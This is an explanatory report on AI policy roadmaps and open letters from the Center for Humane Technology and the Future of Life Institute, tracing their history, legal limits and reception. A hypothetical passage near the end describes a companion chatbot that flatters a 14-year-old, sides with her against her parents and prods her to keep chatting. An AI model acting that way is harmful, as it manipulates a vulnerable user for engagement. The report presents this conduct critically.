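# AI roadmaps from public-interest technology groups: the Center for Humane Technology, the Future of Life Institute and how their proposals are received

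## Who are these organisations, and what is an AI roadmap?

An AI roadmap is a non-binding published programme that states aims for artificial intelligence and the steps (laws, design rules, customs) meant to achieve them. Legislatures, companies and advocacy groups all write roadmaps. The two best-known programmes from American public-interest groups date from 2026. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, chiefly AI, organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In April, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a San Francisco nonprofit that became known for criticising social media, released *The AI Roadmap*. The two programmes overlap a good deal, although CHT was first concerned with phone notifications and FLI with human extinction.

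### The Center for Humane Technology

In February 2013 Tristan Harris, a designer at Google, wrote a 141-slide presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention" and shared it with a few coworkers. Tens of thousands of Google employees eventually looked at it. He complained that small design choices affected enormous numbers of people. In an interview with PBS, he gave the example of a team deciding whether a phone should buzz for every new email. He said the team treats this as a detail, but a billion people then get interrupted at dinner.

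Harris gave the argument a slogan, "Time Well Spent", in a 2014 talk. He had worked it out with James Williams and Joe Edelman, whom the Center for Humane Technology's *Team and Board* lists as the movement's co-founders. They argued that software should serve what people want from their lives rather than maximise their time on the device. Harris left Google in December 2015 to pursue the idea. By January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg was using the same phrase for Facebook's goals, so the slogan had spread widely, though a company could also adopt it while giving up very little.

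CHT launched the following month. The Center for Humane Technology's *Impact and Story* lists its founders as Harris and two other technologists, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, though some accounts trace the organisation back to an earlier nonprofit that Harris ran under the Time Well Spent name. The group planned to lobby from the start. Quartz reported on 4 February 2018 that it would press for a Senate bill, drafted by Ed Markey, to research technology's effects on children's health. A day later, *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018), from the children's advocacy organisation Common Sense Media, announced a joint campaign and promised "A Roadmap for Kids' Digital Well-Being" at a Washington conference that week. The roadmap format of the 2026 document therefore dates back to the group's launch.

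*The Social Dilemma*, a film that Jeff Orlowski directed and Netflix released in September 2020, made CHT famous. In it, Harris, Raskin and other former industry insiders explain how social media companies design for compulsive use. Exposure Labs, a company separate from CHT, produced the film. About 38 million households watched it in the first month. It won two of the seven Primetime Emmys for which it was nominated, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action*, which also gives the group's own figure of more than 100 million viewers by 2025.

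The Center for Humane Technology turned to AI in 2023. Harris and Raskin's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a talk given in San Francisco on 9 March, days before OpenAI released GPT-4, extended their argument about social media to chatbots. The Center's podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), describes social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, because algorithms chose what people saw, and large language models as the second. It argues that companies had competed for attention the first time and were now competing to release products, with the same disregard for consequences. Harris and Raskin had already shown the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Their most quoted claim was that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from failure to control AI. That figure deserves some caution because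 it comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, and only about 17% of the researchers contacted replied.

CHT had 17 staff in 2024. Daniel Barcay is its executive director, and Harris sits on the board with the founders of Change.org and NationBuilder. CHT uses "humane technology" to mean technology designed around people's needs and weaknesses instead of how much of their time or attention it can capture. The argument has stayed much the same since 2013: companies build what their incentives reward, so reformers should change the incentives.

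### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our history* dates the founding to May, the month of its launch event at MIT, while other accounts give March. FLI had no paid staff at first. Krakovna coordinated a group of volunteers, according to FLI's *About us*.

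FLI's original purpose was largely to support research. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had also helped to found, recorded the wording in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014): "To catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life". In January 2015 FLI brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico, and later that year it began giving grants for AI safety research. Its campaigning grew alongside this work. In 2017 FLI gathered 3,700 scientists in support of the UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons and released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons.

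The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now mainly campaigns. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its core mission as to "advocate for a human future" by steering technology, especially advanced AI, towards "pro-human outcomes". FLI and its allies use "pro-human" to describe AI that serves people, stays under their control and does not replace them. Of the 38 people listed in FLI's *Our people*, 20 work on policy, and the job titles include a labour outreach and coalition builder, a state engagement specialist and, in another team, a liaison to American faith groups. Aguirre is president and chief executive, and Tegmark chairs the board. FLI has offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London, and is funded by an endowment from one large donation in 2021.

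FLI's concerns have also widened. In the same answers to common questions, it puts addiction, psychological harm to children and lost jobs on the same path as "uncontrollable superintelligence". CHT has moved in the opposite direction, from addictive apps to AI that escapes human control.

### What charity law allows

Both groups are charities exempt from US income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and their donors can usually deduct what they give. In return, the law restricts the groups' political activity.

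A 501(c)(3) organisation may never support or oppose a candidate for public office, whether with money or a public endorsement. It may discuss issues during a campaign and run even-handed voter education. On 5 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement from its head of US policy on the Senate midterm results, titled "The pro-human movement is winning". It could do so because voting was over. Endorsing a candidate in October would have put its tax exemption at risk.

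Charities may lobby within limits. By default, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of what a charity does, but neither Congress nor the courts have set a numerical threshold. Most charities can instead choose a limit based on their annual charitable spending: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $6.3 million, roughly CHT's total in 2024, could spend about $465,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators.

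The formula is less restrictive than one might expect because the tax rules define lobbying narrowly. Asking a senator to vote for Markey's bill counts as lobbying, but suing a company or commenting on an agency's draft regulation does not. A report for the general public can also argue for a kind of law without counting towards the limit, as long as it doesn't tell readers to call their representatives. The roadmap suits a charity so well partly because staff can write at length about what the law should be while using little of the lobbying allowance.

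### Principles, letters, roadmaps, bills and scorecards

Advocacy groups publish several kinds of document, and much confusion about what CHT and FLI have "proposed" comes from treating them as one.

A statement of principles records what a coalition agrees on. It can unite people who would never agree on a statute because it leaves out most of the details they would dispute, but this also makes it hard to tell when someone has broken it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is an example. Hardin (2026) announced it on FLI's behalf in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, with the backing of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations.

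An open letter makes a single demand at a particular moment and collects signatures. A famous example is FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A letter can put a subject on front pages within days, but its signatories have no power to make the people it addresses comply.

A roadmap pairs aims with steps. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* has seven principles, ranging from building AI safely and transparently to internationally agreed limits and a balance of power in society. The Center's podcast episode introducing it, *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* (2026), describes solutions in "norms, laws, and product design". Critics can respond to such a document point by point, which is an advantage over a list of values. Its weakness is that it addresses lawmakers, engineers and the public at once, so no one in particular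 is responsible if nothing happens. The Future of Life Institute also has a roadmap, *A Better Path for AI*, separate from its declaration.

Some recommendations address one government, such as Tegmark's written testimony for the Senate's AI Insight Forum in October 2023. They can fit the powers and timetable of the body that receives them, but that body is free to ignore them.

A model bill is a text that a legislator can introduce with little change. The most successful American example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which is unrelated to AI. Two legal bodies outside the legislatures drafted it, and every state has enacted at least most of it. A model bill saves a small legislative office months of drafting, but legislators may then remove the parts its drafters cared about most.

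A company scorecard targets firms directly. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had independent experts grade nine AI companies in six domains, using the grading scale of American universities. A poor grade can embarrass a company and give journalists a story. The graders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, because the institute cannot force them to release internal records.

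### A legislature's roadmap

Legislators' roadmaps are not binding either. On 15 May 2024, four US senators, the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a 31-page plan for AI policy. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, report that it was prepared through off-the-record briefings, including the first classified briefing solely on AI for all senators, and nine "AI Insight Forums" with outside participants in autumn 2023.

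The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was firmer about funding than about restrictions. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, a figure taken from an earlier national commission. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" and noted that the senators mostly wanted committees to examine how existing rules might apply to AI.

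Such a document differs from CHT's or FLI's in who receives it. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024) explains that the recommendations went to the Senate committees that write legislation in each field. Schumer, as majority leader, also controlled which bills reached the floor. An idea in the Senate's roadmap therefore had a route to becoming law that no charity can offer. However, everything in the plan had to suit both parties, which limited what the senators could propose. FLI can call for a ban on superintelligence without first securing votes, but it must then find a legislator willing to sponsor one.

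FLI responded a day later. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) praised the senators for taking a step towards "tangible legislation" and for recognising the risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He also called the United States "already far behind Europe" and asked for more action soon. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, were harsher, saying that a long list of proposals was "no substitute for enforceable law". Their criticism was reasonable, since that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI statute. It applies at least as strongly to a charity's roadmap, because charities cannot vote on legislation.

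### Terms the proposals rely on

*Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that outperforms them at only one task, such as chess or proving theorems, does not qualify.

*Human-like design* means features that make a chatbot seem like a person, such as first-person speech, a backstory or declared feelings. The Center for Humane Technology argues that companies choose these features because emotionally dependent users keep chatting and so share more data. The term describes how the product is presented and leaves open whether it has any feelings or experiences.

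A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page for viewers of the documentary of that name, compares the duty it wants for AI companies with the safety trials required of drug makers and the mandatory recalls imposed on car makers. *Product liability* law holds manufacturers responsible for paying for harm caused by their defective products. The two overlap, but a duty of care concerns how the company behaved, while a product liability claim can sometimes succeed against a careful company if its product was defective.

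*Preemption* occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters to both groups because even a weak federal measure could cancel stricter state rules they had helped to win.

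## What came of their earlier principles and open letters?

FLI asked for steadily more over ten years. Its first and most modest request, for research in 2015, produced the most concrete result. It then sought agreement on principles in 2017, a six-month halt to training the most powerful models in 2023, and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

### The 2015 research letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) circulated its first open letter on AI at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and released it on 12 January. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A twelve-page companion document listed research questions in economics, law and computer science. FLI didn't ask any company to stop or slow down.

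Signing carried no obligations, so people who agreed on little else could sign. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in the field, and the founders of DeepMind, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Tegmark had looked for wording that would suit both people who feared superintelligence and those, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning AI. When AI Magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor counted nearly 7,000 signatures, and the total later passed 11,000.

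Within days, Musk pledged $10 million, saying he did so because leading researchers had called AI safety important. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* listed 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, that would share about $7 million. The team leaders included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student and later a prominent safety researcher.

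Some of that money, $1,186,000, came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then closely tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision. Musk had capped the first round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy's staff thought good proposals would go unfunded. They believed the programme was the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety. But they also thought some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, and they found fewer very strong first-round proposals than they had expected from FLI's estimate.

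Because of the reason Musk gave, this letter is easier to connect to its result than anything FLI published later. But he already sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, so the letter did not win over an outsider.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought more than 100 researchers and other experts to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to see whether they could agree on how to develop AI. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), organisers condensed existing reports into a draft list of principles, surveyed the attendees and revised the list before the meeting. Small groups then rewrote it, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. Finally, the organisers polled everyone on every version and kept only those with at least 90% support.

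The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 principles on topics including privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. The fifth is that teams developing AI should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The last allows superintelligence to be developed only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The list drew 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

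The 90% rule favoured sentences that people could read in different ways. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but was bothered by the principle advising against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because he thought it implied that superhuman machines might arrive soon. He called the fear of such machines a distraction and worried more about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* argued that unless companies disclosed what they were building, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to settle the ambiguities fairly.

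California's legislature endorsed the principles on 30 August 2018. Plural's online legislative record, *ACR 215* (2018), lists 73 sponsors for the resolution. The Future of Life Institute called the endorsement historic in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The Assembly endorsed them again in August 2023, by 74 votes to none. That resolution then went to a Senate committee, and Plural's *ACR 96* (2023) records no Senate vote.

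There is little sign that the Asilomar principles restrained the companies whose leaders signed them. By 2023 Hassabis, Sutskever and Amodei held senior posts at competing laboratories. FLI opened its next major letter by quoting their call to plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and complained that nobody was doing so.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

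Companies could keep selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is close to the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and nobody knew how to meet it for a large language model.

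The letter also had a longer list of requests for governments, including a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. Some of these requests, especially liability, appear again in the 2026 programmes.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never defined "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days after publishing the open letter, it tried to address this in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) by proposing to measure the total computation used in a training run and to stop runs above some threshold. That could work in principle, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 had needed, so a rival could not have known whether its own training run used more.

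### Disputes over the signatures

The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of CHT.

Some of the early signatures were fake. Vice reported that people had signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, as LeCun and as China's president, Xi Jinping. Pirate Wires reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Aguirre had confirmed the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake. FLI said the letter had leaked on social media before its release, and pranksters had added names before staff could properly check them. FLI stopped displaying new signatures until staff had verified them.

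Some real signatories had doubts too. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, wrote after signing that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

Musk's signature made it fair to ask whether he wanted rivals to pause while he caught up. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that his foundation was a major donor to FLI. In July, Fortune (2023) reported the launch of his AI company, xAI. He had incorporated it in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter came out. FLI said that its staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and that the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

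### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work FLI cited in the letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, including the biases they pick up from their training text. FLI cited it to support a sentence about the risks of "human-competitive intelligence", but its authors did not believe such intelligence existed and objected publicly on 31 March.

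*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) said that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. It called for regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It supported some of the requests in FLI's letter, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted by Fox Business in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

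FLI replied that the two sets of concerns were compatible, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for action by US regulators against misleading claims about AI. That was a reasonable defence of the organisation but a weaker one of the pause, because only the requests to governments dealt with the harms that Gebru and colleagues had described. A company could have observed the pause in full while its existing chatbot went on causing all of those harms.

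Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, declined to sign the open letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. He argued in Time magazine for an indefinite halt.

### What laboratories and governments did

No laboratory paused. Altman said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he was describing the company's schedule and did not commit to a pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released it in December.

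FLI suspected that the laboratories would have liked to pause but felt they could not. Any company that stopped alone would lose ground to those that continued, so each had reason to wait for the others. FLI hoped a joint public commitment would solve this, but it had no way to check that anyone kept the commitment and no penalty for breaking it. A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) was still describing an "out-of-control and unregulated race".

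Company leaders were quite willing to sign a less demanding statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not require signatories to do anything in particular. Fortune (2023) put Altman at the top of its list of signatories who had not signed the pause letter. Hassabis and Amodei also signed the statement.

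No government imposed a moratorium either, although several public bodies responded to the letter. UNESCO cited it when urging member states to act faster on AI ethics. A dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act answered with their own open letter in April. They shared some of FLI's concerns, rejected its more alarmist statements, and called for an international summit. Britain hosted one that November. The month before, President Biden had ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above a set amount of computation. FLI had suggested that measure, but the order did not require companies to stop training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

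The letter probably helped create the political conditions for some of this, but it is hard to say how much, because ChatGPT had already been alarming and impressing officials for four months when FLI published it.

### Why people signed, and what happened to the news

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

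Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Most did not share the letter's fears of catastrophe. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power, concerns close to those of the letter's critics.

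The paper was coursework. About a quarter of the people contacted responded, and they may have had more complicated views than those who didn't, so its figures can't be applied to all 31,810 signatories. Even so, it is good evidence against treating the number of signatures as a measure of support for the letter's exact demand.

If the main aim was publicity, news coverage is a fairer test than whether anyone paused. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using software to identify the frame, or type of situation, that each sentence evoked. AI coverage grew greatly, and the share of frames concerning danger and risk rose significantly. The method cannot establish what caused these changes.

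*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, reviews research on English-language coverage of generative AI. That research found that attention rose sharply around both technical breakthroughs and policy debates, and that articles on security and regulation were more neutral or negative in tone than business articles. The letter's widely reported call for a moratorium could plausibly produce both effects, but the letter and GPT-4 came out within eight days of each other, and neither study separates their effects. Struckman and Kupiec credited the letter with helping to make AI's risks "almost as mainstream as AI itself", though this was their impression as close observers and they did not measure it.

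### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

FLI published smaller appeals in the meantime, including an October 2023 letter, written with the youth group Encode Justice, that called for three specific US policies. Its next large campaign, the Statement on Superintelligence, began on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in".

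The signatories were a much more varied group than in 2023. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) highlighted the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. FLI's site listed 134,015 in 2026. The count on the campaign's own site, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, includes 5,000 from the same petition run by Ekō, a campaign group.

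FLI released a poll of American adults alongside the statement. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI and 5% supported the present unregulated approach. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not support that. The 95% who did not support the present approach include people with no opinion and people who would be content with modest rules, so 64% is the relevant figure for the statement.

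The 2025 demand is more severe than the 2023 one, and it also shifts the burden of persuasion to those who want to build superintelligence. Under the 2023 pause, any laboratory could have resumed training after six months, regardless of how much safety research had been finished, and anyone wanting an extension would have had to argue for it. The 2025 prohibition would continue until both conditions were met, which requires persuading scientists and the public. Either group could keep it in force indefinitely, so even a system that every expert considered safe would remain illegal if the public didn't want it.

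Another difference is that the pause would have interrupted work under way in 2023, whereas the prohibition applies to systems nobody had built when FLI wrote it, which may be why people with little else in common could sign it.

FLI left the conditions for lifting the ban vague. It did not say who would decide that a consensus exists, or whether public support would be measured by a poll, a legislative vote or something else. Its descriptions of the AI to be banned also differ. The campaign site describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), says "most cognitive tasks", a threshold a developer would reach sooner. FLI's site now dates that announcement to the March after the launch. Russell, who signed, insisted in the announcement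 that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that reading it resembles the licensing of medicines, except that drug regulators don't require public support for a drug to exist.

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has not enacted such a prohibition. Whether any government could enforce one is a separate question. In 2026, AI company employees and some chief executives separately called for a slowdown, but they asked for less than FLI did.

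### "Time well spent" at Facebook and Apple

By contrast, companies agreed almost at once with the social media campaign that CHT's founders ran. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg listed among his goals for the year "making sure that time spent on Facebook is time well spent". Facebook began to show people more posts from friends and family and fewer viral videos. At the end of the month he reported that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, or roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook's revenue in the next quarter was 49% higher than a year earlier.

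The phone makers followed, with Google announcing its Digital Wellbeing tools in May 2018 and Apple announcing Screen Time in June. Screen Time shows iPhone owners how long they spend in each app and lets them set daily limits, which they can dismiss with a couple of taps. Harris had been asking for such features for years, but Apple was also under pressure from others. That January two large shareholders, the investment firm Jana Partners and the California teachers' pension fund, had publicly urged it to help parents limit children's phone use.

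Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel, writing in the Guardian that May, argued that the language of humane technology suited the companies well, because Facebook could accept fewer minutes from each user if those minutes yielded more valuable data, and nobody had asked it to give up any power. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook's own researchers warned that the 2018 redesign, which rewarded posts that drew comments and shares, had encouraged publishers and political parties to post angrier material.

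The campaign changed what companies said and led to some useful phone settings, but companies kept selling users' attention. CHT applied its analysis of that business to its work on AI. In its 2026 roadmap, it still calls for better product design, but it also calls for laws, which companies cannot satisfy just by adopting a campaign's language.

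## What does the Center for Humane Technology's roadmap propose?

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) released *The AI Roadmap* days after the documentary *The AI Doc* opened in American cinemas. In CHT's podcast episode on the report, Harris said the film leaves open how anyone could steer AI towards a better future. The roadmap is CHT's answer to that question, and under each principle it recommends changes to norms (what people expect and tolerate), laws and product design.

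### Norms, laws and design

Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, and Pete Furlong, its senior policy analyst, describe a loop in which public expectations, laws and product design reinforce one another. Once people think of a chatbot as a product, they expect its maker to answer for defects, as they would with a car. That expectation gives legislators a reason to pass laws that expose companies to lawsuits or inspections. Those laws give companies a reason to design more carefully, and people who have used a safer product expect more of the next one.

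Furlong compares AI safeguards to seat belts and airbags, and the history of seat belts suggests that norms don't have to change before laws do. The US government required belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Use climbed towards 90% after states began fining people who didn't wear them. Carlton puts more weight on culture, calling it "upstream from politics", but the law did much to change the culture around seat belts.

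The loop can also work against CHT's aims. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users who wanted a more human-like product complained that they had lost a warm companion, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days.

The podcast's hosts asked which single change should come first. Furlong chose clear lines of accountability for companies, and Carlton chose rights and protections for people. Harris estimates that it took 13 years to get from early warnings about social media to serious trials. Carlton expects the process to be faster for AI because the public has recognised its harms sooner.

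### Testing before release and answering for harm

The first principle is that companies should build AI safely and transparently. The Center for Humane Technology accuses them of cutting corners on safety tests, releasing products they don't fully understand and encouraging employees to keep quiet. Good evidence supports the last charge in at least one case. In 2024 journalists discovered that OpenAI's terms let it cancel departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped those terms.

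The Center for Humane Technology wants it to be the norm that a company shows its product is safe before releasing it to the public. Its *AI Legislative Guide*, written for lawmakers' offices, proposes safety tests that a system must pass before release, independent audits and certification, and protection for whistleblowers. Furlong wants the testing to continue after release so that it doesn't become a formality. The center's *AI in Society* favours more research into building systems that people can understand, control and correct.

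CHT often compares this burden of proof to those in medicine and aviation, but a chatbot's uses are less clearly defined. A drug company tests a medicine for a stated condition at a stated dose, so it is clear what passing means. People use the same chatbot to write code, fill in tax forms and talk about a dead parent. Somebody has to choose which uses to test, and how well the chatbot must do, before the burden of proof means much. CHT's narrower demand for AI in therapy is easier to apply. Developers would have to test such systems rigorously, and licensed professionals would supervise them.

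The second principle is that AI companies owe the public a duty of care. CHT complains that they face few consequences for foreseeable harm. It wants people to regard AI as a product rather than a service and to hold companies, not users, responsible for what goes wrong. It also wants legislators to write both ideas into law. CHT's *Areas of Work* describes the resulting obligation as "forward-looking" because developers would have to anticipate risks before anyone was hurt. Companies would build in reasonable protections from the start instead of adding them after a scandal.

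### Rights, treaties and concentrated power

The fifth principle of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), "rights and freedom", covers a wide range of complaints. Companies train models on people's work without permission, criminals use AI for fraud and to make sexual images of people without their consent, and both companies and governments track people on a new scale. CHT wants people to control their own data and likeness, and companies to stop treating users' behaviour as a raw material. Harris also proposes a ban on mass surveillance. The principle combines several campaigns, since these problems fall under copyright, criminal law, privacy law and the constitutional limits on the state, and a statute that solved one would leave the others untouched.

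The sixth principle calls for internationally agreed limits on AI. CHT blames governments and companies for reasoning that if they don't build a system, someone else will. CHT fears AI that escapes human control and AI that escalates a conflict faster than people can respond. On CHT's podcast, Harris proposes barring companies from putting AI into sensitive infrastructure unless they can verify that people control it. Raskin encourages people with the right skills to arrange unofficial talks between countries.

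A country could on its own adopt Harris's infrastructure rule. Limits on military AI are harder to adopt, because each side would want to check that the other was complying. The legislative guide proposes no treaties, which makes sense for a document that also addresses state legislators.

The seventh principle concerns power. The Center for Humane Technology objects that a few companies, and sometimes single individuals inside them, make decisions for everyone while spending heavily on computing and political influence. It wants ordinary people to have a say and to share the gains. Its most practical suggestion is that governments obtain independent technical analysis instead of relying on industry's. It also favours more competition and public participation in development.

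These aims conflict. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) also fears the spread of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, because they may help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Giving powerful models away would weaken the largest companies but increase this danger. Strict testing would reduce the danger, but large companies can afford audits and certificates far more easily than small ones. CHT acknowledges both risks and hopes to balance them, but a legislator considering a particular bill will often have to prioritise one.

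### A teenager's companion chatbot

CHT's three levers are easiest to follow in the third principle, that design should centre human well-being. Carlton says companies once competed for attention and now compete for intimacy, because data from long, personal conversations improve their models.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Longer chats don't always benefit the company, because a subscriber on a flat fee costs more to serve the more they chat. The incentive to prolong chats is stronger where companies use chat logs to target advertisements. The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, says Meta has begun doing this.

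A 14-year-old might talk every night to a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner. It has a name and a life story. It tells her it missed her, agrees with her complaints about her parents and asks another question whenever she is about to stop. Common Sense Media put the share of teenagers who have tried such products at 72%, according to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine.

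For a girl who uses a chatbot, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) would start by changing how the people around her think about it. Under CHT's norm "Don't humanise AI," her parents and teachers would call the chatbot a company's product, not her friend. If it harmed her, they would ask what the company had done wrong before asking what she had done wrong.

The law would then require the company to test the chatbot before release and to shield minors from features known to be harmful. Other groups have written more exact definitions. The *Model State Law* from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, would bar companies from offering anyone under 18 a chatbot that simulates feelings, simulates a relationship, or nudges the user to come back for emotional support. It would also require "reasonable age verification systems." In November 2025, Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot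 restrictions* reported on a similar framework that would reserve human-like chatbots for adults.

A law that covered only "companion" apps would miss much of the problem, because the girl could have much the same conversations with ChatGPT. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and general chatbots that people use for companionship.

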